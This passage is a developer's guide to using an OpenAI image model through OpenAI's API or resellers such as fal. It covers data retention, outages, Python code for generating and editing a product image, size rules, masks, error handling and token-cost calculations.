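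Developers can change most of this. One setting in the request stops fal from storing the prompt and result in the customer's history, and another determines when the files expire and who can open them. Deleting a finished request removes the output files but not the uploaded photograph, which must be deleted separately. fal offers zero retention through its sales team, but says that whoever deploys a model controls its logs. For GPT Image 2, that would presumably be the partner.

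Pixazo requires reference images to be publicly accessible. Neither its API documentation nor Pollo AI's gives a retention period. Cloudflare marks the model "Zero data retention" but doesn't explain whether that covers OpenAI's logs when the customer supplies the API key. Getting the retention terms in writing would be safer for anyone with confidential pictures.

Some firms also need their data to stay in one region. OpenAI can store data in ten regions but lists processing in only three: the United States, Europe and, for a few text models, the United Arab Emirates. GPT Image 2 is on the list of eligible models, but GPT Image 2.5 and 2.6 were not as of November. Outside the United States, the customer needs OpenAI's approval for stricter retention controls. OpenAI also adds 10% to the price of eligible models released since 5 March 2026, including GPT Image 2. OpenAI's guarantees don't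 cover other companies' services, so a platform's customer needs a separate commitment from the platform.

### What happens in an outage

When a model is overloaded, OpenAI returns error 503 with a message to wait and try again. If OpenAI is down altogether, a customer who uses its API directly can only wait or switch to another provider.

Switching to fal may not help during an OpenAI outage, since fal's copy of GPT Image 2 probably runs at OpenAI or Microsoft. If it runs at OpenAI, both routes could fail together. A platform or gateway can also fail while OpenAI is working. A second supplier of the same model still protects against a locked account or a fault limited to the first supplier.

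A different model is a better backup, and platforms make switching easier because the customer already has an account and working code. The pictures will look different, so a shop should choose the substitute and test it before it needs one. fal doesn't charge for requests that fail because of server errors, and Pixazo doesn't charge for what it labels system errors.

### The choice for three buyers

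A hobbyist who only wants to try the model should start in fal's playground. For a small program, OpenAI's $5 minimum is low and 20 images a minute is plenty, so using OpenAI's API directly makes sense unless verification is a problem. Pixazo also advertises $5 of free credit. According to its sales article, the credit comes with sign-up and requires no credit card, but according to its model page, it comes only with the first payment.

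A firm that already uses OpenAI should normally keep using its API directly. It already has an account, a spending history that counts towards its usage tier and perhaps a data retention agreement, and a platform would add an intermediary. If the firm already buys its computing from Microsoft, it could also consider Foundry. Pixazo, a competitor of Foundry, says Microsoft's service offers uptime guarantees and private deployment but is more complicated to set up.

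Platforms make the most sense for products that use many models. AdGreetz's *GPT Image 2 on FAL* describes how the advertising software company added the model to a menu of image models. The company sends text-only requests to fal's generation endpoint and requests with reference images to its edit endpoint. Connecting to each model maker separately would mean more accounts, bills and code. But if most of a product's images come from GPT Image 2, the developer could call OpenAI directly for those and use fal for the rest. Keeping the supplier's API address and settings in one part of the code would help, since Pollo AI has already changed its address once.

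## Generating and editing images through the API

A GPT Image 2 request to OpenAI or fal takes only a few lines of code. The two companies use different setting names, defaults and mask formats, so code written for one won't work with the other unchanged. The Python examples below make and then edit a picture of a coffee bag labelled "Summit Roast", a sample product that fal uses to advertise the model. Code written now may not work for long, because OpenAI plans to shut gpt-image-2 down on 10 February 2027, according to its list of deprecations.

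### A new image from OpenAI

```python
import base64
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()   # finds the secret key in OPENAI_API_KEY
prompt = ("Product photo of a coffee bag on a wooden table. "
          "The label reads 'Summit Roast' above a drawing of a mountain.")

made = client.images.generate(
    model="gpt-image-2",
    prompt=prompt,
    size="1536x1024",
    quality="medium",
)

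with open("bag.png", "wb") as f:
    f.write(base64.b64decode(made.data[0].b64_json))
```

The program sends this to v1/images/generations and waits. The reply contains the picture as base64, a plain-text encoding that makes the file about a third larger. The last two lines turn the text back into a PNG file. GPT Image models always return base64, according to *Images*, OpenAI's reference for these endpoints. The reply also gives the number of tokens used, which is worth saving because it determines the bill.

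The request should always specify the model. In May, the generations endpoint still defaulted to DALL·E 2 if a request specified no model and used no GPT Image settings, and the edits endpoint defaulted to GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI has since shut both models down.

### The same image from fal

```python
import fal_client   # finds the secret key in FAL_KEY

fal_made = fal_client.subscribe(
    "openai/gpt-image-2",
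    arguments={
        "prompt": prompt,
        "image_size": {"width": 1536, "height": 1024},
        "quality": "medium",
    },
)

print(fal_made["images"][0]["url"])
```

fal returns a link to the picture, along with details such as its width, height and file type. The shop's program should download the file and keep its own copy, since the link can expire. Setting sync_mode to true makes fal return the image data directly and leave the picture out of the request history.

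The subscribe call looks like a single request, but it does three jobs:

1. It submits the request to fal's queue and gets back a request ID.
2. It checks the status until the picture is ready.
3. It uses the ID to fetch the result.

A developer can also make these calls separately, or use a webhook instead of checking the status. The program then needs to store only the ID, so it can restart halfway through and still collect the image. OpenAI's image endpoints require the connection to stay open until the image arrives, and they have no call for collecting it later. That's fine for a script generating one coffee bag image, but it's a weakness on a website where shoppers close the page or lose their signal.

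fal also offers a direct call, named run, that skips the queue and works more like OpenAI's.

### The settings

| Setting | OpenAI | fal |
|---|---|---|
| Size | size; default auto | image_size; default landscape_4_3 for new images, auto for edits |
| Quality | quality; default auto | quality; default high |
| Number of images | n; 1 to 10 | num_images; 1 to 4 |
| File format | output_format; PNG, JPEG or WebP | Same |
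| Compression | output_compression; 0 to 100, for JPEG and WebP | Same |
| Content filter | moderation; auto or low | enable_safety_checker; default true |
| Previews while waiting | stream, with partial_images from 0 to 3 | A separate stream call |

If a request doesn't specify quality, fal uses high, which costs about four times as much as medium for a square image. OpenAI uses auto, which lets the model choose the quality, so the developer can't predict the price. It's better to set quality and size explicitly with either supplier.

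OpenAI suggests low quality for drafts. Sending the same prompt again at high quality will produce a different image, because neither OpenAI nor fal lists a seed, the number some image models use to repeat a picture. A developer who likes a draft can send it to the edits endpoint as a reference image and ask for a more detailed version, which should stay closer to the draft than a new request would.

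fal's *GPT Image 2 API*, a short summary for programmers, lists a limit of 4 images per request. Requesting several images gives several attempts at the same prompt, which is useful when a label might be misspelled.

PNG is the default format and loses no detail. JPEG is faster, according to OpenAI, so it suits pages where someone is waiting for the image. The compression setting probably works like the quality slider in a photo editor, where 100 keeps the most detail. OpenAI's guide is confusing here because it describes a value of 50 as compressing the image by 50%, yet the default is 100, which would then compress every JPEG completely. Saving the same image at 50 and at 100 would show which way the scale runs.

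With streaming, the API sends up to three partial images before the final one. This makes the wait feel shorter, but each partial image adds 100 output tokens to the bill. If the final image is ready early, the API may send fewer partial images than the developer requested.

OpenAI filters prompts and images under both options of the `moderation` setting. The default, `auto`, is meant to limit some kinds of content that may be unsuitable for children, and `low` makes the filter less strict. A coffee seller has no reason to change the default. At fal, only authorized customers can turn off `enable_safety_checker`, and even then fal describes the result as "relaxed screening".

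If shoppers can write their own prompts, OpenAI also recommends sending a `safety_identifier`, a code of up to 128 characters for each user. The shop should create it by hashing the username or email address (scrambling it so it's hard to reverse), so OpenAI can tell users apart without receiving their names. `safety_identifier` replaces an older setting called `user`, which still works.

### Which sizes work

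GPT Image 2 accepts thousands of sizes, as long as they meet all four of OpenAI's rules:

- Both edges are multiples of 16 pixels.
- Neither edge is longer than 3,840 pixels.
- The long edge is at most three times the short edge.
- The image has between 655,360 and 8,294,400 pixels in total.

A program can check them before it sends anything:

```python
def size_ok(w, h):
    return (w % 16 == 0 and h % 16 == 0
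            and max(w, h) <= 3840
            and max(w, h) <= 3 * min(w, h)
            and 655_360 <= w * h <= 8_294_400)
```

The first size below passes, and each of the others breaks exactly one rule.

| Size | Edges divided by 16 | Ratio | Total pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1536 × 864 | 96 and 54 | 1.78:1 | 1,327,104 | Passes |
| 1920 × 1080 | 120 and 67.5 | 1.78:1 | 2,073,600 | Fails: 1,080 isn't a multiple of 16 |
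| 1024 × 576 | 64 and 36 | 1.78:1 | 589,824 | Fails: too few pixels |
| 4000 × 2048 | 250 and 128 | 1.95:1 | 8,192,000 | Fails: one edge is too long |

All three failures come from figures on fal's page for the model. The page uses 1920 × 1080, the standard HD screen size, as its example of custom dimensions and lists a price for it. fal may adjust the size before passing the request on, but it doesn't say so. A developer who needs exactly 1920 × 1080 can request 1920 × 1088 and crop eight rows of pixels.

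The 1024 × 576 size is fal's landscape_16_9 preset, which fal uses in its sample request for the Summit Roast bag. That preset and two more of fal's six, portrait_16_9 and the 512 × 512 square, are below OpenAI's minimum. Either fal may generate a larger image and shrink it, or its list of dimensions may be out of date. The width and height of one result would show what size the preset delivers, and explicit dimensions avoid relying on the preset.

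The page's specification table gives the longest edge as 4,000 pixels, but the same page later gives 3,840, as do fal's API documentation and OpenAI. The table also gives the minimum area as 655,340 pixels instead of 655,360, so both figures look like copying errors, and 3,840 is the number to use.

OpenAI calls sizes above 2560 × 1440 experimental, including the 4K images that sellers advertise, but doesn't explain what might go wrong. It also lists 2048 × 2048 as a popular size without a warning, although that has more pixels than 2560 × 1440. It makes sense to test a few dozen 4K images before generating a whole catalogue of them. Cloudflare's gateway avoids the experimental sizes by listing only auto and three fixed sizes, none larger than 1536 × 1024.

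### Editing the coffee bag

Suppose the seller likes the bag but wants it on a marble counter. This request sends the saved picture to v1/images/edits with a mask:

```python
change = ("Product photo of a coffee bag on a white marble counter. "
          "Replace only the table. Keep the bag, its shape and colours, "
          "the words 'Summit Roast', the mountain and the camera angle "
          "exactly as they are. Add no other text.")

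edited = client.images.edit(
    model="gpt-image-2",
    image=open("bag.png", "rb"),
    mask=open("mask.png", "rb"),
    prompt=change,
    size="1536x1024",
    quality="medium",
)
```

The reply has the same form as before, with the picture in base64. At fal, the request goes to a different endpoint and uses links instead of files:

```python
fal_edited = fal_client.subscribe(
    "openai/gpt-image-2/edit",
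    arguments={
        "prompt": change,
        "image_urls": [fal_made["images"][0]["url"]],
        "mask_url": mask_url,   # link to a black-and-white mask
        "quality": "medium",
    },
)
```

The input here is the link from the first fal request. The seller can also upload a photograph from their computer to fal's file storage, which returns a link, or send the image as base64. A link to the seller's website can fail if the site's host blocks fal as a suspected bot. Some older examples on fal's model page use the address fal-ai/gpt-image-2/image-to-image and a setting named mask_image_url, but the current API documentation uses the names shown here.

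The prompt describes the finished picture, then the change, then everything that should stay the same. OpenAI's mask example also describes the whole scene, a sunlit lounge with a pool containing a flamingo, though only the flamingo is new. fal's prompt template ends with a line for constraints such as "preserve face" or "no extra text". For a product, it is sensible to name the exact words on the label, since a general instruction to keep the bag the same doesn't specify which details matter.

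The bag may still change. The reseller APIYI warns that, when asked to remove a background, the model repaints the subject instead of tracing its outline, so poses and fine details can shift. That fits what Yan and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

### Reference images

Both suppliers accept up to 16 input images. At OpenAI, each must be a PNG, WebP or JPEG under 50 MB. Some or all can be references for a new picture rather than images to edit. In OpenAI's example, the user sends photographs of a body lotion, a soap, a bath bomb and an incense kit and asks for a gift basket containing all four. The coffee seller could send photographs of the bag and a mug and ask for a breakfast scene.

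OpenAI's Python library uploads the image files with the edit request. In February, OpenAI also began accepting edit requests that refer to images by link or file ID. Uploading the files is safer with GPT Image 2, because the announcement of that change predates the model and covers only older ones.

### Masks

An OpenAI mask is a PNG with an alpha channel, which records how transparent each pixel is. Fully transparent areas mark what the model should change. To replace the table, the seller would make the table transparent and leave the bag solid. The mask must have the same dimensions as the picture, and if there are several input images, it applies to the first. OpenAI's guide lists a mask size limit of 50 MB, but its reference lists 4 MB, so it's best to stay under 4 MB.

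fal's masks are black and white, and white marks the area to change. This can go badly wrong when moving code between suppliers. OpenAI publishes a script that turns a black-and-white mask into one with an alpha channel, and the script makes the black areas transparent. Run on a mask made for fal, it would protect the table and tell the model to change the bag. The colours need inverting first:

```python
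from PIL import Image, ImageOps

fal_mask = Image.open("fal_mask.png").convert("L")   # white = change
mask = Image.new("RGBA", fal_mask.size)
mask.putalpha(ImageOps.invert(fal_mask))             # transparent = change
mask.save("mask.png")
```

The model also may not follow the mask's exact shape, according to OpenAI, which describes masking as "entirely prompt-based". fal promises that "unrelated pixels remain untouched", but OpenAI made the model, so its description is the better one to plan around. If the label has to stay identical, the seller can use the same mask to cut out the original bag and paste it over the edited picture. This works only if the bag hasn't moved, and the edges and shadow may need retouching.

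### Input fidelity and transparent backgrounds

Code written for GPT Image 1.5 may include input_fidelity, a setting that controls how closely the model preserves details from the input images. Developers have to remove it for gpt-image-2, because the model always processes input images at high fidelity and the API doesn't allow this to be changed. OpenAI's reference from May misleadingly describes the setting as available on GPT Image 1.5 "and later models", with low as the default. High fidelity helps with labels and faces, but it can increase the number of input tokens for an edit.

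At launch, GPT Image 2 returned an error if a request set `background` to `transparent`. After the preview of transparent backgrounds began in August, a developer in the forum thread *Transparent backgrounds are now available in preview for GPT-Image-2 in the API* found that the solid parts of the images were very slightly see-through, with alpha values of about 253 instead of 255. Another developer was pleased with the edges on product shots.

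The preview seems to be over. The reseller APIYI reports that OpenAI ended it on 30 September and that all 21 of APIYI's test requests failed on 15 October. OpenAI's changelog doesn't record the end of the preview, but APIYI's account is credible because it quotes the error message and gives the number of calls. fal still lists `transparent` as an option, but a request that uses it will probably fail.

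Asking for transparency in the prompt doesn't help either, because the model may draw a grey-and-white checkerboard. The seller can ask for a plain background and remove it with a separate tool such as rembg, or use a later model that supports transparency.

### When the Responses API is a better fit

OpenAI recommends the image endpoints for making or editing a single picture from one prompt. The Responses API suits a conversation, such as a design assistant where a customer asks for a bag, then a darker label, then a different mountain. Here a language model makes the bag and then changes its label:

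```python
first = client.responses.create(
    model="gpt-6.2-astra",
    input=prompt,
    tools=[{"type": "image_generation", "model": "gpt-image-2"}],
)

second = client.responses.create(
    model="gpt-6.2-astra",
    previous_response_id=first.id,
    input="Make the label dark green. Change nothing else.",
    tools=[{"type": "image_generation", "model": "gpt-image-2",
            "action": "edit"}],
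)
```

The second request's previous_response_id points to the first exchange, which already contains the picture, so the request doesn't include it again. A developer can also pass the ID of a particular image, which is useful if the customer wants to return to an earlier version. According to OpenAI's changelog and pricing notes, the tool works with gpt-image-2.

The action setting has three values:

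- **generate** always makes a new picture.
- **edit** always changes an existing one, and returns an error if the conversation doesn't contain an image.
- **auto**, the default, lets the language model decide.

Auto is convenient in an open conversation, where "try a blue one" could mean a new bag or the same bag in blue. If the website has separate buttons for "new design" and "change this design", the developer can tell from the click which the customer wants and should set the action to match.

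The Responses API also accepts input images as links, base64 or file IDs. With a file ID, a program can upload a product photo once and use it in many requests. The API also accepts masks through the input_image_mask setting.

The language model rewrites the prompt before passing it to the image model. The rewrite may add useful detail, but it's a drawback for product pictures because it may weaken an instruction about what must stay the same. OpenAI returns the new wording in the `revised_prompt` field, which is the first thing to check when a label changes unexpectedly.

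Small changes may build up over a long series of edits, since each edit starts from the result of the last. If a picture has to match a real product, it's probably better to collect the customer's requests and apply them to the original photograph in a single edit.

### When a request fails

A failed request returns a status code, such as 400 or 503, and usually a short reason that a program can read. The program should use the reason to decide what to do, because one status code can cover problems that need opposite responses.

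| Problem | OpenAI | fal | Send it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid size | 400 | An error that should identify the bad setting | Only after fixing the size |
| Too many requests | 429 | The request waits in the queue | Yes, after a pause |
| Overload or outage | 503 for overload; other server errors | 500, downstream_service_unavailable | Yes, after a pause, if fal marks it retryable |
| Timeout | A server error, or no reply before the program gives up | 504, generation_timeout | Yes, a limited number of times, if fal marks it retryable |
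| Moderation block | moderation_blocked | 422, content_policy_violation | Only after changing the prompt or images |

OpenAI's errors for invalid settings name the parameter at fault. The forum thread */v1/images/edits rejects gpt-image-2* shows one, with the type invalid_request_error, the parameter "model" and the code invalid_value. An invalid size should look much the same, with "size" as the parameter. (The developer who started the thread concluded that gpt-image-2 couldn't accept input images at all. OpenAI's documentation shows that it can, so the fault was probably specific to that request or account.)

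A 429 error can mean that the customer has reached a rate limit or, with the code slow_down, that traffic has grown too quickly. Both problems pass with time, and if OpenAI specifies a wait, the Retry-After header gives it. But OpenAI also returns 429 when an account reaches the monthly spending cap its owner has set. Waiting a few seconds won't fix that, so the program should stop and alert somebody.

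OpenAI says complex prompts can take up to two minutes. A program that times out after 60 seconds will therefore report some images as failed while OpenAI is still generating them, and OpenAI may still charge for them. A three-minute timeout is more sensible for OpenAI's image endpoints, and any server between the program and OpenAI needs a similar one. If a large image keeps timing out, a smaller size or lower quality may help.

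Some outages outlast a few quick retries. OpenAI marked a July 2026 incident resolved 13 minutes after identifying the problem, according to its notice *Elevated API error rates and latency on gpt-image-2 model* (2026). A catalogue job should set failed pictures aside and retry them later, but a shopper waiting for a picture needs an error message much sooner.

A moderation block from OpenAI looks like this:

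```json
{
  "error": {
    "code": "moderation_blocked",
    "type": "image_generation_user_error",
    "moderation_details": {
      "categories": ["violence"],
      "moderation_stage": "output"
    }
  }
}
```

The stage shows where the block happened. "Input" means the prompt or an uploaded image, "output" means the generated picture or a later check on it, and "unknown" is a rare fallback. The categories are broad labels such as harassment, self-harm, sexual and violence. OpenAI doesn't always include these details, so a program should work without them.

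OpenAI advises against automatically resending a blocked request unchanged. Retrying after an output block might work, since the next picture will be different, but repeated attempts waste time and could make an innocent customer look like someone testing the filter. OpenAI suggests showing the user a general message and keeping the details in the developer's logs. If a request for a coffee bag image is blocked at the input stage, the developer would look for an odd phrase in the prompt or something in the photograph's background.

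fal gives less information about a block. fal says the content may have triggered its own filter or a partner's, and its documented error has no extra fields for the stage or category. A product that lets the public write prompts will get some false alarms, and its developers will find them easier to diagnose when calling OpenAI directly.

fal also reports errors in two formats. A problem with the model or its input produces a list under the name "detail", in which each entry has a type, a message and the location of the fault. The sample timeout error from fal also repeats the prompt, so a shop that logs errors may be storing customers' text without realizing it. For failures in fal's own systems, fal's *Request errors* describes a simpler reply with a sentence of explanation and an error_type, which also appears in a header named X-Fal-Error-Type. A program has to handle both.

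Status codes are especially unreliable at fal because it returns 400 for `downstream_service_error`, a problem communicating with an outside service. Many programs treat every 400 as the customer's mistake and don't retry the request, but this error may be worth retrying.

Developers should check which retries fal already makes before adding their own. fal retries queued requests up to 10 times after crashes, network faults and timeouts in its own systems. It doesn't retry direct calls made with `run` or `stream`, although its Python client repeats some failed `run` calls. A program that resends a failed queue request three times could cause as many as 40 attempts at one image, counting the original request.

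## Calculating the cost at OpenAI's rates

At OpenAI's standard rates, a GPT Image 2 picture costs from about a sixth of a cent to 71 cents, depending on its size, shape and quality setting. Each reference image adds at most about 1.2 cents. OpenAI publishes its token rates and a calculator for output images, but it doesn't explain the calculator's formula or how it counts tokens for reference images. Developers have worked out both, and their formulas match real token counts closely enough for budgeting.

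### The token rates

OpenAI charges for the text in a request, the images in it and the images it returns. The rates below are per million tokens.

| Tokens | Standard | Cached | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text input | $5.00 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| Image input | $8.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Image output | $30.00 | None | $15.00 |

OpenAI announced the standard and cached rates at launch, and its *API Pricing* still listed them in June. For most requests, the output accounts for nearly all of the cost. The medium-quality picture of the Summit Roast bag uses 1,372 output tokens, which cost 4.1 cents, while its prompt costs less than 0.02 cents.

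Cached rates apply to input that OpenAI has recently processed and can reuse, such as a product photo that reappears later in a conversation. OpenAI says these rates apply only to the image tool in the Responses API, so a shop that repeatedly sends the same photo to v1/images/edits pays the full rate each time.

The launch announcement also listed a price of $10 per million text output tokens, which buyers can ignore because GPT Image 2 returns only images. OpenAI's *GPT Image 1.5* lists the same price for the previous model, which could return text, so OpenAI may have copied the line from the older price list.

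### Is the half-price row a price cut?

On 23 November 2026, OpenAI's pricing page listed gpt-image-2 at $2.50 for text input, $4 for image input and $15 for image output, half the launch rates. A separate table listed the newer GPT Image 2.6 models at $5, $8 and $30. The lower figures do not necessarily mean that OpenAI had halved the older model's price.

The lower figures are Batch prices, since OpenAI charges half price for Batch. On both 12 October and 6 November, OpenAI listed both GPT Image 2.5 models twice, at full price in one table and half price in the other. The page also lists text models twice, with gpt-6-astra's input at $10 in one table and $5 in the next.

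The page was more confusing in late September, when OpenAI listed only GPT Image 2.5 in the standard price table and only GPT Image 2 in the half-price Batch table. A developer explains in the forum thread *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* that version 2.5 had launched without Batch support. OpenAI had replaced GPT Image 2 with the newer models in the standard table but had no Batch price to list for them yet.

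The standard rates for GPT Image 2 are almost certainly still $5 and $8 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. OpenAI's pricing page no longer has a standard row for the model, and its model page no longer gives a price. But the image guide from mid-November lists the same output price, $30 per million tokens, for GPT Image 2, 2.5 and 2.6. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 Flare* lists input rates of $5 and $8 and adds that "Token rates match GPT Image 2".

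### Getting the Batch price

To use Batch, a developer puts many requests into one file and gives OpenAI up to 24 hours to complete them. OpenAI's *Create batch* lists both the generations and edits endpoints as supported. The process has four steps:

1. Write a text file with one request per line, each with its own ID and the same settings as an ordinary request.
2. Upload the file and start the batch.
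3. Check its status until it finishes.
4. Download the results and match them to the requests by ID, because they may come back in a different order.

One file can hold up to 50,000 requests and 200 MB, according to OpenAI's *Batch API*, and all the requests must use the same model. The size limit matters for edits because a 2 MB photograph takes up about 2.7 MB as base64, so a file would hold only about 75. Links or file IDs would take up almost no space, but they may not work with GPT Image 2, so it's worth testing a small batch first.

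Batch has its own rate limits, so a new customer can process a catalogue without being held to 20 images a minute. If a batch isn't finished within 24 hours, OpenAI cancels the remaining requests and charges only for the completed ones. The shop should download its pictures promptly, because OpenAI's Batch guide says the results file is deleted after 30 days, although its data guide says Batch data stays until the customer deletes it.

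### The formula for output tokens

The developer who found the odd token counts in *Livestream starting now* proposed digging through the website's JavaScript for an explanation. The thread *Gpt-image-2 output pricing calculator* sets out the formula that came from this kind of digging. It starts with a number *q* for the quality setting: 16 for low, 48 for medium and 96 for high. The next step scales *q* by the shape of the picture and rounds the result to the nearest whole number:

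$$s = q \times \frac{\text{short edge}}{\text{long edge}}$$

The token count is then as follows, rounded up:

$$\text{tokens} = q \times s \times \frac{2{,}000{,}000 + \text{pixels}}{4{,}000{,}000}$$

For a high-quality 1024 × 1024 picture, *q* is 96. The edges are equal, so *s* is also 96, and *q* × *s* is 9,216. The picture has 1,048,576 pixels, which makes the fraction 0.762144. Multiplying 9,216 by that fraction gives 7,023.9, which rounds up to 7,024 tokens. At $30 per million tokens, the picture costs 21.1 cents.

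For a 1536 × 1024 image, *s* falls to 64 because the short edge is two thirds of the long one. The product *q* × *s* is now 6,144 and the fraction is 0.893216, so the image uses 5,488 tokens and costs 16.5 cents.

In Python, the calculation looks like this:

```python
def output_tokens(quality, w, h):
    q = {"low": 16, "medium": 48, "high": 96}[quality]
    long, short = max(w, h), min(w, h)
    s = (2 * q * short + long) // (2 * long)    # nearest whole number
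    return -(-q * s * (2_000_000 + w * h) // 4_000_000)   # rounds up
```

The function doesn't check that OpenAI accepts the size, so a program should run size_ok from the previous section first. It gives these token counts and prices:

| Size | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 196 ($0.006) | 1,756 ($0.053) | 7,024 ($0.211) |
| 1536 × 1024 | 158 ($0.005) | 1,372 ($0.041) | 5,488 ($0.165) |
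| 2048 × 2048 | 397 ($0.012) | 3,568 ($0.107) | 14,272 ($0.428) |
| 3840 × 2160 | 371 ($0.011) | 3,336 ($0.100) | 13,342 ($0.400) |
| 2880 × 2880 | 659 ($0.020) | 5,930 ($0.178) | 23,719 ($0.712) |

Quality affects the price much more than size does. A high-quality square image costs about 36 times as much as a low-quality one. Increasing the size from 1024 × 1024 to 2048 × 2048 quadruples the pixels but only doubles the price.

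This makes low-quality drafts cheap. A designer could make ten low-quality square images for 6 cents, send the best one back as a reference image for just under a cent, and pay 21 cents for a high-quality version. The total is about 28 cents, compared with $2.11 for ten high-quality attempts.

### Why a larger image can cost less

At high quality, a 3840 × 2160 image costs 3 cents less than a 2048 × 2048 one, even though it has almost twice as many pixels. OpenAI acknowledges that a larger non-square image can use fewer tokens, but doesn't explain why.

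This is because the cost depends on the image's shape as well as its size. The long edge always counts as *q*, and the short edge counts as a fraction of that, so a square gets the largest possible value of *q* × *s*. In the last two rows of the table, 3840 × 2160 and 2880 × 2880 have the same number of pixels, but the square costs 78% more.

Some algebra makes the pattern clearer. Without the rounding, *s* is *q* times the short edge divided by the long edge, and the number of pixels is the short edge times the long edge. Putting both into the formula gives:

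$$\text{tokens} \approx \frac{q^2}{4{,}000{,}000} \left( \text{short}^2 + 2{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{\text{short}}{\text{long}} \right)$$

The long edge now appears only once, as the divisor of the short edge, so lengthening it alone lowers the price. A high-quality 3072 × 1024 banner uses 3,952 tokens, or 12 cents, although it has three times as many pixels as the 21-cent square.

Rounding also causes small jumps in the token count. At medium quality, a 1200 × 1200 picture uses 1,982 tokens. Widening it to 1216 pixels lowers *s* from 48 to 47, and the count drops to 1,951. Widening it again to 1232 pixels leaves *s* at 47, so the extra pixels raise the count to 1,962.

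A shop that needs square product pictures can use the shape rule to save 22% at high quality. It would request 1536 × 1024, ask for the product in the middle with empty space on both sides, and crop the result to 1024 × 1024. This is only worth doing if the model reliably keeps the product within the middle two thirds, because one unusable picture cancels the saving on about three and a half good ones.

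### What a reference image costs

OpenAI bills reference images at $8 per million tokens but doesn't publish how it counts those tokens for GPT Image 2. Its image guide refers readers to the cost section of its vision guide, where OpenAI says the calculator doesn't cover GPT Image models and refers readers back to the image guide. Among GPT Image models, OpenAI gives a counting rule only for GPT Image 1, which it has shut down.

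A developer worked out the rule for GPT Image 2 by sending images of many sizes and recording the tokens that OpenAI reported. According to the resulting thread, *OpenAI must document the input image pricing of gpt-image-2 (so I did)*, OpenAI's count behaves as if it followed these steps:

1. If the longest side is under 1,024 pixels, enlarge the image until that side reaches 1,024, but never to more than twice its original size.
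2. Cover the image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, counting partly filled ones as whole.
3. If the grid of patches is more than three times as long as it is wide, add patches to the short side until it isn't.
4. If there are more than 1,536 patches, shrink the grid in proportion until it fits.

Each remaining patch counts as one token.

| Reference image | Grid of patches | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
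| 256 × 256 | 16 × 16, after enlargement to 512 × 512 | 256 | $0.002 |
| 768 × 768 | 32 × 32, after enlargement to 1024 × 1024 | 1,024 | $0.008 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | $0.008 |
| 1536 × 1024 | 48 × 32 | 1,536 | $0.012 |
| 1536 × 1536 | 48 × 48, reduced to 39 × 39 | 1,521 | $0.012 |
| 4096 × 2048 | 128 × 64, reduced to 54 × 27 | 1,458 | $0.012 |

Suppose the coffee seller sends a 1536 × 1536 photograph and asks for a low-quality 1024 × 1024 edit. The photograph divides into 48 × 48 patches, or 2,304, which is over the cap. The largest square grid that fits is 39 × 39, so OpenAI bills 1,521 tokens for the photograph, or 1.2 cents. The finished picture costs another 0.6 cents. The total is about 1.8 cents, three times the price in OpenAI's table, which covers only output.

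At high quality, the same photograph adds only about 6% to the bill, but 16 reference images at the cap cost about 20 cents.

Shrinking a photograph rarely saves money. A 512 × 512 copy costs the same as a 1024 × 1024 original because of the enlargement step, and anything smaller loses detail the model may need. Cropping is more useful. If the billed patches reflect the model's input, a large square photograph is reduced to about 1248 × 1248 pixels, so a coffee bag that fills the frame would keep far more of its small print than one photographed from across a room. Cropping can also lower the cost of very long images. A 2048 × 512 banner costs 1,408 tokens, while a 1536 × 512 section of it costs 768.

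The seller can use both formulas to calculate the cost of editing a whole catalogue. The figures below are for 1,000 edits at 1536 × 1024, each with one input photograph of the same size and a 60-token prompt.

| Quality | Photographs | Prompts | Finished pictures | Total | Total with Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | $12.29 | $0.30 | $41.16 | $53.75 | $26.87 |
| High | $12.29 | $0.30 | $164.64 | $177.23 | $88.61 |

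OpenAI also charges for images the seller discards. If the seller discards one in four, each usable medium-quality image costs 7.2 cents instead of 5.4.

### Charges that are easy to miss

**Partial images.** At 100 output tokens each, three previews cost 0.9 cents, more than a low-quality square.

**The chat model in the Responses API.** If gpt-6-astra reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200, it adds 2 cents to the bill, more than the price of three low-quality square images. For the same number of tokens, gpt-6-luna adds 0.02 cents, and it may be good enough if the chat model only has to pass requests along.

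OpenAI can also charge twice for a photograph in the conversation, once when the language model reads it and once when the image model uses it. Under OpenAI's published rules, a 1024 × 1024 photograph counts as 1,229 tokens for gpt-6-astra, which costs 1.2 cents. Using the same photograph in the image model costs another 0.8 cents.

Regional processing carries a 10% surcharge, which raises the price of a high-quality square image from 21.1 to 23.2 cents. OpenAI adds the same percentage on its FedRAMP endpoints, which are for customers that need the US government's security standard for cloud services.

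The developer behind the input formula found that OpenAI adds 6 text tokens to every generation request, and that edits with GPT Image 2 carry one more for each image sent. These extra tokens cost almost nothing, but they make the billed token count slightly higher than a count of the prompt alone.

### Is it cheaper than GPT Image 1.5?

GPT Image 2 costs less than GPT Image 1.5 did for landscape and portrait images, but more for square images unless they're low quality. The prices below are OpenAI's, which are the same for portrait and landscape.

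| Quality | Shape | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Square | $0.009 | $0.006 | −33% |
| Low | Landscape | $0.013 | $0.005 | −62% |
| Medium | Square | $0.034 | $0.053 | +56% |
| Medium | Landscape | $0.050 | $0.041 | −18% |
| High | Square | $0.133 | $0.211 | +59% |
| High | Landscape | $0.200 | $0.165 | −18% |

The rate per million output tokens fell slightly, from $32 for GPT Image 1.5 to $30 for GPT Image 2, so the difference in cost per picture comes from how many tokens each model uses. With GPT Image 1.5, the cost was roughly proportional to area, so a landscape picture with 50% more pixels cost about 50% more. A high-quality square picture uses 7,024 tokens in GPT Image 2, up from 4,160 in GPT Image 1.5. Switching high-quality work to GPT Image 2 therefore saves money overall only if at least about seven in ten pictures aren't square.

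The comparison is different for edits, because reference images seem to cost less on GPT Image 2. According to the forum thread, OpenAI counted tokens for GPT Image 1.5's reference images by GPT Image 1's rule, always at high fidelity. By that rule, a 1024 × 1024 photograph used 4,354 tokens and cost 3.5 cents on GPT Image 1.5, compared with 0.8 cents on GPT Image 2. A high-quality square edit with three such photographs cost about 24 cents on either model, and GPT Image 2 was cheaper for edits with more than three.

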